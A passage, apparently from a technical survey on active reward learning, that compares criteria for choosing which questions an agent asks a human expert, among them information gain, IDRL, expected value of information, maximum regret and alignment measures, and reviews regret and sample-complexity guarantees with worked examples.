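IDRL and the rules that aim to learn the reward itself both score a question by how much uncertainty the answer would remove. An older approach from decision theory scores it by how much the agent expects its return to rise once it can act on the answer. Under this approach, a question scores zero if its answer can't change the agent's choice, however much the answer reveals.

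*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this idea to prenatal testing. The tests for chromosomal abnormalities carry a risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depends on how a woman feels about more than 70 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. The algorithm starts from a prior over preferences, which could come from a database of earlier patients, and repeatedly asks the question with the highest value. It stops when the expected regret of its current recommendation falls below a threshold.

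### What an answer is worth

If the agent had to stop asking now, it should follow the policy that is best for the mean of its posterior, because return is linear in the rewards. With $\bar r_D(s)$ as the mean reward of state $s$ after the answers in $D$, the agent expects a return of

$$V(D) = \max_\pi \sum_s f_\pi(s)\, \bar r_D(s)$$

A new answer changes the mean rewards and may change which policy is best. The expected value of information is the average rise in $V$:

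$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[V(D \cup \{(q, y)\})\big] - V(D)$$

The expected gain in return from asking a question can't be negative. Averaged over the possible answers, the updated mean rewards equal the current ones, so an agent that ignored the answer would expect the same return as before. The agent gains only from answers that make it switch policies.

With two policies and a Gaussian belief, there is an exact formula. Let $m$ be the mean difference in return and $\tau^2$ the amount by which the answer reduces the variance of that difference. Before the agent hears the answer, the updated mean is itself a Gaussian quantity with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. The agent switches if the updated mean has the opposite sign to $m$, which gives

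$$\mathrm{EVOI} = \tau\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right) - |m|\, \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

The difference in return between the food robot's two policies is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 2. If the person reports how much better the apple is, the variance falls to 0.22, so $\tau^2$ is 1.78 and $\tau$ is 1.33. The table shows how the question's value depends on the apple's expected lead.

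| Expected lead of the apple | Chance that the answer changes the choice | Value of the question | Information about the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.10 nats |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.10 nats |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.10 nats |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.10 nats |

The question is worth about ninety times as much in the first row as in the last, but its information gain is the same in both because information gain does not depend on the expected lead.

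The value of better decisions is measured in the same unit as return, so the agent can compare it with the burden of asking. If answering a question is as bad for the person as losing 0.1 in return, the robot should ask when the lead is 1 but not when it is 2. Information is measured in nats, which have no such conversion to a person's time.

### The most informative threshold isn't the most valuable

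Chajewska and colleagues ask patients to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $s$ and the worst otherwise. The choice shows whether the patient's utility for the certain outcome is above or below $s$. They prove that if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question always uses an $s$ at which two strategies are equally good.

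The warehouse robot example shows why choosing questions to improve decisions differs from seeking information. Suppose the robot's belief about the loading bay's reward is Gaussian with mean 8.25 and standard deviation 1.5, and the expert will say truthfully whether the reward is above some threshold. The robot should shuttle if the reward is above 7.5.

| Question | Information about the bay | Value |
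|---|---|---|
| Is it worth more than 8.25? | 1 bit | 0.15 |
| Is it worth more than 7.5? | 0.89 bits | 0.20 |

The answer to the second question determines what the robot should do. The first question splits the possibilities evenly, but if the answer is no, the robot would stay in the workshop, which would be a mistake if the bay is worth 8. IDRL's score would favour the first question too, because the difference in return is a linear function of the bay's reward.

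This calculation relies on truthful answers. Chajewska and colleagues also treat each answer as a hard constraint, although they point out that people make most of their mistakes near their point of indifference.

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) studies recommender systems that ask a user to pick a favourite from a set of products. It shows that, under very general assumptions, when questions are valued by how much they improve decisions, the most valuable set to ask about is also the best set to recommend.

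The argument is short if the expert never makes mistakes. Take any question with two possible answers, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the policies the agent would follow after each. If the agent instead asked the expert to choose between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and followed the choice, it would do at least as well, because the expert always picks the better of the two. So if the agent can show the expert any pair of policies, it never needs to ask about one it wouldn't be willing to follow. Viappiani and Boutilier later summarized this result in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries: There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!*

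### Computing the value

Valuing questions by better decisions takes a lot of computation, because every possible answer to every candidate question leads to its own mean reward, and the agent has to find the best policy for each. With 500,000 comparisons and two possible answers to each, the agent has to solve a million planning problems per round. Viappiani and Boutilier say the optimisation is usually prohibitive.

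An agent that keeps a small set of candidate policies $\Pi_c$ can avoid the planning. With posterior samples $w_1, \dots, w_M$, it can approximate the value by

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) \approx \sum_y \max_{\pi \in \Pi_c} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid q, w_m)\, G_{w_m}(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_c} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} G_{w_m}(\pi)$$

This takes little more work than the usual estimate of information gain, and it reuses the same samples. But the estimate can be wrong if the candidate set leaves out a good policy. In the example of the guest who wants either tea or coffee, bringing a tray of both always returns 9. Asking the guest raises the robot's return from 9 to 10, so the question is worth 1. Thompson sampling never proposes the tray, and with only tea and coffee as candidates, the robot would calculate that the question is worth 5. Adding the policy that is best for the current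 mean reward to the set would correct this.

### When no single question is worth asking

The main objection to this criterion is that it can assign zero to every question even when several answers together could change the decision. Suppose a robot can serve soup, which returns 5 for certain, or a curry with chilli and coconut. The curry returns 8 if the owner likes both ingredients and 0 otherwise, and the robot gives each a 50% chance, independently. The curry's expected return is 2. If the owner says yes to chilli, it rises to 4, which is still less than 5. The same is true of coconut, so neither question has value on its own. If the robot asks both, it has a 25% chance of switching to the curry and gaining 3, so the two answers together are worth 0.75. Information gain assigns a positive value to each question, because either one gives 0.31 bits about the difference in return.

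Noisy answers are a more ordinary cause of the same problem. Suppose the warehouse robot is 95% sure that the bay is worth 9 rather than 6, and asks the expert to compare "shuttle" with "stay". At a temperature of 1, an answer of "stay" lowers the odds in favor of 9 only from 19 to 7. The robot would shuttle whichever answer it got, so the question has a value of exactly zero. The robot would switch to staying only after three more answers for "stay" than for "shuttle". The formula for Gaussian answers never gives exactly zero, because a Gaussian answer can be arbitrarily surprising, but an expert who only names the better option cannot give such extreme answers.

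An agent that stopped whenever the best question had no value would therefore stop too early. Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule avoids this by using the expected regret of the current recommendation, which is the most that any series of questions could gain. In the curry example this regret is 0.75, so the robot would keep asking questions. Since the questions would have tied scores, it could use information gain to choose between them.

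A full solution would plan the whole series of questions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* models questioning as a decision process whose hidden state is the user's preferences, so a question can be valued partly for making later questions useful. Chajewska and colleagues consider the full calculation intractable and look only one question ahead.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, set out a framework that covers both ways of valuing a question. After its last question, the agent takes an action and suffers a loss. Each choice of loss defines a measure of uncertainty, which is the expected loss of the best available action. If the action is to state a probability for each reward function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one, the measure is entropy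 and the reduction in it is information gain. If the action is to choose a policy and the loss is the policy's regret, the expected reduction in the measure is the expected value of information.

A question lowers expected entropy if its answer could change the agent's belief about the reward, but it lowers expected regret only if some answer would change the policy. An agent that could plan all its questions should choose them by expected regret, since its goal is to minimize regret. For an agent that looks only one question ahead, entropy can be better at identifying questions that will help reduce regret later.

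### Robots that decide when to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses the expected value of information to decide when a robot should ask a question during a task, and which question to ask. Before deployment, the robot learns to estimate the future return of each action under many preferences. During the task, it can ask a person to compare two actions it could take next, such as slowing down and overtaking. It asks the most valuable question if that question's expected value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise continues the task.

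To estimate the return of an action, the robot averages over policies that are each computed as if the person's preferences were known. This is too optimistic, because it assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after this step. The robot also assumes that it will never ask another question, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel, because the robot will probably ask again wherever the possible preferences would lead to different actions. They report that the approximations work well in practice and leave the theory to future work.

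Implementing the formula as printed would make the value of every question exactly zero, because the formula picks the best action separately for each possible preference before averaging. The robot has to average over preferences first and then pick one action, as the formula for $V(D)$ does.

In a study, 22 people each answered questions from a simulated car under three methods. Of the two comparison methods, one asked at random times and the other asked when the value of the car's best action was uncertain.

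| Average result | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the car asked at important points (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question asked in consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

Most of the uncertainty rule's questions were repeats. The rule triggered a question whenever uncertainty was high, even if the answer would not reduce that uncertainty. People rated the value-based method significantly higher than random questions on all five survey statements, but significantly higher than the uncertainty rule only on the timing of questions.

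These results show that it helps to consider what an answer would change, but neither competing method used information gain. Lindner and colleagues did not test IDRL against the expected value of information. The case for either measure over the other therefore rests more on arguments and small examples than on experiments.

### Maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues take regret as their target but look for the largest possible mistake instead of the average one. They describe preferences by weights $w$ that give each path a cost $c$. If path $P$ is best for $w^P$ and path $Q$ is best for $w^Q$, the regret of choosing $P$ when $w^Q$ is true is a ratio:

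$$R(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c(Q, w^Q)}$$

The agent asks the user to compare the two paths with the highest score

$$P(w^P \mid D)\, P(w^Q \mid D)\, \big[R(w^P, w^Q) + R(w^Q, w^P)\big]$$

A high score means that both sets of weights are still plausible and that each path would be a bad choice if the other set were true, so the user should find the two paths easy to tell apart. The agent can compute the paths in advance. In Wilde and colleagues' simulations, the method learned the desired behaviour from fewer questions than a competing method, and its questions were easier to answer.

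The ratio may help explain why Lindner and colleagues could not reproduce the method's reported strength. It makes sense only if all costs are positive, and it changes when the same constant is added to every cost, even though this doesn't affect any comparison between paths. For example, costs of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 2, but adding 10 to both reduces the ratio to about 1.09. Rewards in Lindner and colleagues' experiments could be negative, so they used the difference in return instead, as Wilde and colleagues had suggested to them. They also replaced the original constant-error model with a GP reward model, but the original gave comparable results in preliminary tests, so the regret measure and the environments are more likely to explain the failure to reproduce the results.

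The score has its own weakness because it counts the probability of each sampled set of weights separately, not the total probability of all the weights that share a best path. Suppose there are 200 equally probable samples, and path A is best under 150 of them, path B under 49 and path C under one. If the mutual regret between A and C is slightly higher than between A and B, the agent asks about A and C, although B is 49 times as likely as C to be the best path. The expected value of information would favour comparing A with B.

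### Expected policy divergence

Daniel and colleagues proposed another rule in 2015, which asks the question whose answer would change the current policy most. Lindner and colleagues describe the calculation for a candidate question:

1. Find the best policy for the current mean reward.
2. Imagine a high answer, at an upper confidence bound of what the agent expects.
3. Update the reward model with that answer and find the new best policy.
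4. Score the question by the distance between the two policies.

Daniel and colleagues measured the distance between two policies with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Most of Lindner and colleagues' policies never randomise, so the divergence isn't well defined for them. In small environments, Lindner and colleagues instead counted the states where the two policies choose different actions.

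Step 3 requires a lot of computation because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every imagined answer. A gridworld with 100 cells has 100 possible ratings and 4,950 possible comparisons, so choosing one comparison takes 4,950 planning problems. Lindner and colleagues could not run the method in their MuJoCo experiments because it required too much computation.

IDRL found better policies than this rule in the gridworlds, where the rule could be run. One reason is that a large change in policy need not be a large improvement, since two policies can take different routes through many states and still earn almost the same return. The rule can also miss an important question because it considers only a high answer. Suppose the warehouse robot currently prefers "shuttle" by a small margin. A low rating of the loading bay would make it switch to "stay", but a high rating would leave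 its policy unchanged, so the rule gives the question a score of zero.

### Choosing what the reward has to get right

The criterion of Ellis and colleagues avoids planning. The designer supplies an alignment measure $a(w, w')$, which is high when two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. The goal is to maximise the alignment between the learned reward and the true one. The agent doesn't know the true reward, so it draws two reward functions from the posterior and treats one as the truth and the other as its estimate. It asks the question after which two such draws would have the highest alignment on average.

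Calculated directly, this would require new posterior samples for every answer to every question. Bayes' rule makes it possible to use the current samples instead, by weighting each one by how well it predicts the answer:

$$q^* \in \arg\max_q \sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w, w'}\big[P(y \mid q, w)\, P(y \mid q, w')\, a(w, w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(y \mid q, w'')\big]}$$

The alignment of two reward functions doesn't depend on the question, so with 100 samples the agent computes a table of 10,000 values once per round and reuses it for every candidate. Ellis and colleagues test three measures:

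- The log-likelihood measure takes a set of test questions and checks whether each reward function gives high probability to the answers that the other implies.
- The EPIC distance compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that can't change the optimal policy. It needs the reward of individual transitions.
- The ρ-projection turns the returns of a fixed set of trajectories into choice probabilities, using the Boltzmann model, and measures the distance between the two resulting lists.

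The designer can take the test questions or trajectories from the environment where the agent will work, even if the expert answers questions about a different environment.

Ellis and colleagues prove that information gain is a special case. They set $a(w, w')$ to the logarithm of the posterior probability of $w$ after the answer. The second draw $w'$ then appears only in $P(y \mid q, w')$, and averaging over it cancels the denominator. This leaves the expected logarithm of the posterior probability, which is minus the expected entropy after the answer. The entropy before the answer is the same for all questions, so the best question has the highest information gain. However, this choice of $a$ fits the idea of alignment only loosely, because it doesn't compare two reward functions and it changes with the question.

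A designer could also set $a(w, w')$ to minus the regret of following the best policy for $w$ when $w'$ is true. The agent would then need to find a policy for each sample, but it would avoid the problem of zero values. For the warehouse robot that is 95% sure about the bay, two random draws disagree with probability 0.095, and a disagreement has a regret of 1. One comparison of "shuttle" with "stay" lowers the expected regret between draws from 0.095 to 0.090, so the question has a positive value even though no single answer would change the robot's choice.

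Ellis and colleagues compared their measures with information gain in three experiments. Each experiment collected answers in one domain and tested the learned reward in another. Simulated experts gave all the answers, and about 95% of the answers were correct.

| Experiment | Where the agent asked | Where the reward had to work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial trajectories with 15 features | Features drawn from a normal distribution | Ten of the features almost always near −1 or 1 | Both measures tested beat information gain, and each did best on its own scale |
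| A robot arm that feeds a patient | A Sawyer arm | A Jaco arm | All three measures beat information gain on all three scales |
| Quality of Reddit comments | A forum for questions to vets | A forum about philosophy | Both measures tested beat information gain, and log-likelihood did best on both scales |

The improvement in transfer reached 85%, probably in part because the measures, unlike information gain, could use examples from the new domain where the reward would be applied. This advantage is legitimate when a designer has such examples, but the result doesn't show that the criterion would outperform information gain when the agent asks questions and acts in the same environment.

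The experiments also measured how well the learned reward agreed with the true one, not the return of a policy trained on it. They therefore show that an agent can learn the chosen aspects of a reward faster by asking questions that target them, but not how much its decisions improve. Ellis and colleagues didn't compare their method with IDRL or maximum regret, both of which need policies.

### When the effects of a policy are uncertain too

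All these criteria assume that the agent can predict what a policy does and is uncertain only about how good the result is. For an exoskeleton, the effect of a control setting on the user's body is also unknown. Park and Collins have the agent learn two models together. A forward model predicts outcomes, such as the user's energy use, from the control policy. An inverse model infers from the user's preferences how much each outcome matters.

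Ordinary information gain works poorly here because the agent may design an informative comparison that it can't produce. If the forward model is wrong, the user experiences different outcomes from the ones the agent planned. Park and Collins instead choose each trial by looking one step ahead:

1. Collect a target set of policies whose predicted outcomes would make informative comparisons with the last trial, and whose effects are still uncertain.
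2. For each candidate policy, predict the outcomes and preferences that a trial might produce.
3. Update both models on each of these imagined results.
4. Calculate how much uncertainty would then remain about comparisons in the target set, and run the candidate that is expected to reduce it most.

A trial can therefore score well by revealing something about the user's preferences or by teaching the agent how to produce better comparisons later. The score still measures information rather than return, but unlike one-step value, it accounts for later questions.

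In simulations with eight outcomes, the agent needed 958 queries with random trials, 563 with information gain and 413 with the lookahead to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. When Park and Collins increased the number of outcomes, information gain eventually did worse than random trials, while the lookahead kept its advantage. At two minutes per query, someone would still spend almost 14 hours in the device for 413 queries. On a test set without the closest comparisons, the lookahead reached the same error after about 50 queries.

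The final policies differed less. After 1,000 queries, the lookahead and information gain did about equally well when the agent could choose from the full range of policies. The lookahead did better when new restrictions on the device ruled out some settings and the agent had to choose again. This suggests that its extra knowledge helps mainly when the agent reuses what it learned for decisions it did not face during questioning. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people.

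The table compares the criteria, with the main computing cost of each.

| Criterion | What it aims at | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the reward | Less entropy in the whole reward function | A posterior and a model of the answers | Scoring the questions, with no planning |
| IDRL | Less uncertainty about the difference in return between two candidate policies | Candidate policies and their visitation frequencies | Training a few candidates whenever the agent redraws them |
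| Expected value of information | A higher return from the policy chosen after the answer | The best policy after each possible answer | A planning problem per possible answer, or a search through a fixed set of policies |
| Maximum regret | Exposing the costliest plausible mistake | Sampled reward functions, their best policies and comparisons of full trajectories | A planning problem per sampled reward function, which the agent can solve in advance |
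| Expected policy divergence | The largest change in the current policy | An imagined answer and a distance between policies | A planning problem per candidate question |
| Alignment | Agreement between plausible reward functions in the respects the designer chooses | An alignment measure and examples from the place of use | Comparing every pair of posterior samples, with no planning for the three measures tested |
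| Forward-and-inverse lookahead | Less uncertainty about comparisons near the boundary of the user's preferences | Models of both outcomes and preferences | Simulated updates of both models for each candidate trial |

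## What can be guaranteed about the resulting policy?

A designer who has chosen a rule for scoring questions still doesn't know how many questions the agent will need, or how good its policy will be at the end. Theorems answer this for some methods, but the answer depends on what the agent is trying to minimise. If only the final policy matters, the agent should minimise its simple regret, which is the regret of the policy it returns after its last question. If people have to live with its behaviour while it learns, it should minimise its cumulative regret, the sum over all rounds:

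$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[G(\pi^*) - G(\pi_t)\big]$$

Lindner and colleagues evaluate only the final policy. In their setting, cumulative regret would be the sum of the regrets of the policies IDRL would return if it stopped after one question, after two questions, and so on.

Kone and Jamieson cite a proof that no algorithm with low cumulative regret can be the most efficient at identifying the best policy in every decision process. In one of their test environments, the best action at the start rarely leads to certain states, while several bad actions lead straight to them. An agent that avoids bad actions takes a very long time to learn what to do in those states. Their algorithm, which optimizes only the final policy, had its largest advantage in this environment.

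### IDRL as a bandit problem

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) provides the theory closest to IDRL. In a transductive linear bandit, an agent must find the best item in one set by measuring items from another set. In the paper's example, a bartender wants to recommend an expensive whiskey but offers the customer only cheap ones to taste. Each item in either set is represented by a known vector, and its value is the inner product of that vector with an unknown vector shared by all of them.

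Lindner and colleagues show that their problem has this form if the states and actions are finite, the set of candidate policies is fixed, and every question is a linear reward query. The unknown vector is then the reward $r$, the items are the policies' visitation frequencies $f_\pi$, and the measurements are the questions' weights $c_q$.

Fiez and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of questions. Let $v_\pi = f_{\pi^*} - f_\pi$, let $\lambda_q$ be the share of its questions that the agent spends on $q$, and let the noise have variance 1. Any method that finds the best policy with probability at least $1 - \delta$, whatever the true reward, needs on average at least

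$$\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\; \min_\lambda \max_{\pi \neq \pi^*} \frac{v_\pi^\top A_\lambda^{-1} v_\pi}{(v_\pi^\top r)^2}, \qquad A_\lambda = \sum_q \lambda_q\, c_q c_q^\top$$

questions. The numerator measures how uncertain a difference in return remains per question asked, and the denominator is the square of the true difference.

For the food robot, the only difference that matters is the apple's reward minus the corn's. The table shows the bound for a 5% chance of error. In the comparisons, the person reports how much better the apple is than the corn.

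| Questions | Apple better by 1 | Apple better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, divided equally among all four foods | 17 | 1,700 |
| Ratings of the apple and the corn only | 8.5 | 850 |
| Comparisons of the apple with the corn | 2.1 | 210 |

Choosing the right questions reduces the number needed by a factor of eight here, but if the best policy's lead were ten times smaller, every entry would be a hundred times larger. No rule for choosing questions can avoid this increase if the agent must identify the best policy exactly.

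Fiez and colleagues also give an algorithm, RAGE (Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination), that comes close to the bound:

1. Put every item on a list of possible winners.
2. Find the shares $\lambda$ that make the most uncertain difference between any two listed items as certain as possible.
3. Take enough measurements in those shares to estimate every difference to a set precision.
4. Remove each item that clearly trails another.
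5. Make the required precision twice as fine and return to step 2, until one item is left.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, RAGE returns the best item, and its number of measurements exceeds the lower bound only by logarithmic factors and a small overhead per round.

IDRL uses almost the same formula as RAGE. If the reward is linear in known features and the prior is infinitely wide, IDRL picks the two policies with the largest $v^\top A^{-1} v$, where $A$ now counts the questions already asked. It then asks the question that reduces this quantity most. RAGE instead considers all pairs at once and plans a batch of questions. Lindner and colleagues therefore call IDRL an adaptive version of RAGE.

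This is a similarity between formulas and does not bound the number of queries that IDRL needs. RAGE's guarantee depends on removing items in step 4, and IDRL has no such step. With fixed candidates, IDRL doesn't adapt to the expert's answers, because its variances don't depend on them. Fiez and colleagues prove that a plan made in advance can need about $d$ times as many measurements as an adaptive one, where $d$ is the number of unknown parameters. IDRL becomes adaptive when it draws new candidates from its posterior, but then the set of items keeps changing and the theorem no longer applies.

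### Directed information gain

The score that IDRL gives a question also has a precedent. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, study agents that act in every round, earn a reward they don't see, and observe some other noisy measurement. They define the directed information gain of a measurement $q$ about a difference $v$ as

$$I(q; v) = \ln \frac{\mathrm{Var}[v^\top r]}{\mathrm{Var}[v^\top r \mid q]}$$

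This is exactly twice IDRL's score for a Gaussian belief, so the two rank questions identically.

The later *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) gives much the same reason for this measure as Lindner and colleagues do, and adds that ordinary information gain can make an agent too conservative in practice.

Kirschner and colleagues use the measure to minimise cumulative regret. Their agent follows Russo and Van Roy in minimising the ratio of squared regret to information, with an estimate in place of the true regret. How fast its regret grows depends on what it can observe:

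- If the agent can compare the plausibly optimal actions by taking only plausibly optimal actions, regret after $n$ rounds grows roughly as $n^{1/2}$.
- If it sometimes has to take an action that it knows to be bad, regret grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$.

An experimenter aligning a laser, for example, can measure the beam by putting a screen in it, but then no light reaches the target in that round. If there is no other way to measure, the slower rate applies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after a million rounds would be 1,000 at the faster rate and 10,000 at the slower one. An agent that can compare any two options achieves the faster rate. This holds even for the linear answer model that IDRL uses for comparisons, because the proof requires only subgaussian noise.

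Kirschner and colleagues prove that these rates still hold when directed information gain replaces ordinary information gain. The 2023 paper proves the same for a slightly different definition. Neither result covers IDRL, because both concern an agent that weighs information against regret. Questions cause no regret in Lindner and colleagues' setting, so IDRL uses only the information term.

### A guarantee for demonstrations

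Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries an agent makes when learning from demonstrations. In each query, the agent picks a starting state and the expert demonstrates what to do from there. The agent aims for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This probability comes from the agent's posterior, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the expert.

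Their acquisition function, PAC-EIG, depends on the immediate regret of the agent's current policy $\pi$. This is the return that the agent would lose by following $\pi$ for one step in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s))$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best possible return from $s$. For every state and every alternative action $a$, the agent considers how far $a$ beats its own choice, $Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))$, and sorts its choice into one of three classes:

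| Lead of the alternative action | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Correct |
| Above 0 but below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ | Approximately correct |
| $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ or more | Not correct |

The factor $1 - \gamma$ accounts for losses adding up over many steps. An agent that loses $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step has a total discounted loss of $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the warehouse robot plans to drive from the dock to the loading bay, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, so the threshold is 0.5. The plan is correct if the bay is worth 9. If the bay is worth only 6, the workshop is better by 0.75, which is more than the threshold, so the plan does not count as approximately correct. With $\varepsilon = 2$ the threshold would be 1, and it would.

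The agent doesn't know the labels, because they depend on the reward. It asks for a demonstration from the starting state that gives the most information about them:

$$s_0^* \in \arg\max_{s_0}\; I(\tau; E \mid s_0, D)$$

where $\tau$ is the expert's trajectory and $E$ is the full set of labels. To estimate this, the agent draws samples of $Q^*$ from its posterior and groups the samples that produce the same labels. It then measures how much the expert's predicted actions differ between groups. While it is learning, the agent follows the policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state.

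The theorem assumes finite sets of states $S$ and actions $A$, known transition probabilities, a Boltzmann-rational expert with known $\beta$, and $\delta$ of at most 1/2. The agent must also be able to ask about any state. The expected number of queries before some policy meets the PAC condition is then at most

$$\frac{4 \ln 3\; |A|^3 (|A|-1)^4 |S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

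The proof has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the condition, the current policy has a regret of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability above $\delta$. A regret that large requires an immediate regret of at least $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ in some state. There are $|S|$ states, so in at least one of them this happens with probability at least $\delta/|S|$.
2. In that state, the agent's action also has a probability of at least $1/|A|$ of being optimal, because the agent chose the action most likely to be so. The expert would act differently in the two cases, so watching the expert there gives at least a certain minimum of information about the labels.
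3. The labels have finite entropy. The agent can't keep gaining the minimum for ever, so it must meet the condition after a bounded number of queries.

The bound is very loose. For the warehouse robot, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the guaranteed minimum is 0.0003 nats per query. If the robot thinks 6 and 9 equally likely, seeing one choice at the dock gives 0.087 nats, about 270 times as much. With 100 states, four actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound exceeds two billion queries for any $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$. It therefore proves that the method doesn't get stuck, but it is too loose to use for planning how many queries to make.

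A method for choosing demonstrations can get stuck on uninformative ones. An older heuristic (Kweon et al., 2023) starts demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In the gridworld with the jail cell, the expert acts at random in the jail, so the heuristic started every demonstration there and the agent learned nothing from them. Both PAC-EIG and information gain about the reward found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

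Bajgar and colleagues also ran two gridworld tests in which every cell had its own random reward. In a 10 by 10 world with only two possible starting cells, the expert gave an action for one state at a time. A version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero regret by the 50th query and met the PAC condition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. Plain PAC-EIG did only about as well as choosing queries by information gain about the reward. The bound above applies to the plain version, but Bajgar and colleagues expect most of the analysis to extend to the weighted one.

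In an 8 by 8 grid world where the agent could start anywhere, choosing questions to reduce regret worked as well as choosing them to learn the reward. When every state is a possible start, few rewards are irrelevant. ActiveVaR, an older method that asks about the state with the highest plausible regret, did about as well.

ActiveVaR can still choose a poor question, because it doesn't distinguish a mistake in a state from mistakes that come later. Suppose each action in one state gives a reward of either 2 or −2 and leads to another state, where each action gives either 10 or −10. The agent doesn't know which action is good in either state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ActiveVaR asks about the earlier state, since an agent that starts there can make both mistakes. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the answer lowers its expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the later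 state would lower it to 1.

### Cumulative regret with comparisons

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that learns from comparisons while every policy it tries counts towards its regret. In each of $T$ episodes, the agent runs its current policy and a fixed baseline policy for $H$ steps each. The expert compares the two trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry model. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

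$$\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, I_\pi(\chi; \text{data})$$

where $\chi$ is what it wants to learn about the environment and $\lambda$ sets how much it values information. In a large problem, learning every detail would take too long. Qi and colleagues therefore divide the possible environments into $K$ groups whose members have nearly the same consequences for the choice of policy, and $\chi$ depends only on the group.

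Russo and Van Roy's ratio of squared expected regret to information gained appears only in the proof. If this ratio, $\Psi$, is bounded, the agent can have high regret in an episode only if it also learns a lot. The group has entropy at most $\ln K$, which limits how much the agent can learn, so cumulative regret is at most about $\sqrt{\Psi\, T \ln K}$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the final bound is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

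This rate is good in the long run, but the bound is weak when the expert has answered few questions. With 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can lose at most 10 per episode. If there are also 20 states and 4 actions, the bound falls below 10 only after 8,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem also assumes posterior consistency, meaning that the posterior concentrates on the true environment as the data grow. This is a strong assumption for comparisons because they can't reveal a constant shift in the rewards, so the posterior can't single out the true reward unless the prior already excludes the shifted versions. The shift is harmless here, so a weaker form of the assumption might be enough. The bound also includes a fixed number of episodes, $T_0$, that may pass before the posterior has concentrated, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

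A more serious problem is that the information term includes the numerical reward of every step, which the expert never reveals. The proof adds up this information over all episodes and limits the total to $\ln K$. But the agent's record contains only trajectories and comparisons, so the sum can repeatedly count the same unseen rewards as new information and exceed this limit. This may explain why the bound has no term for how often the expert makes mistakes, although an agent needs more answers from an expert who chooses almost at random. Until someone closes this gap, the claim that comparisons achieve a better rate than earlier work proved for observed rewards is doubtful.

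*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) proves a bound on the final policy's simple regret, averaged over the prior. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts from recorded comparisons by raters of varying competence, then samples both rewards and transition probabilities from its posterior. A good final policy is also IDRL's goal, but the bound is for posterior sampling and doesn't transfer to IDRL's rule for picking questions.

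### What an optimal rate looks like

Kone and Jamieson's algorithm, PIPS, reaches the best possible rate for identifying a policy, though with much richer feedback. As described earlier, it draws decision processes from a widened posterior until it finds a challenger, one in which its current policy is not optimal. It then explores the states and actions where the challenger's predictions differ most from its own estimates. An agent that must be right with probability at least $1 - \delta$ needs on average at least

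$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \ln \frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

episodes. The quantity $\Gamma$ is the value of a game. The agent picks a way of exploring, and an opponent picks the decision process with a different best policy that is hardest to tell apart from the true one. $\Gamma$ is the information per episode that the agent can still collect to rule it out. The food robot's bound has the same structure, with the opponent choosing rewards that make the corn as good as the apple.

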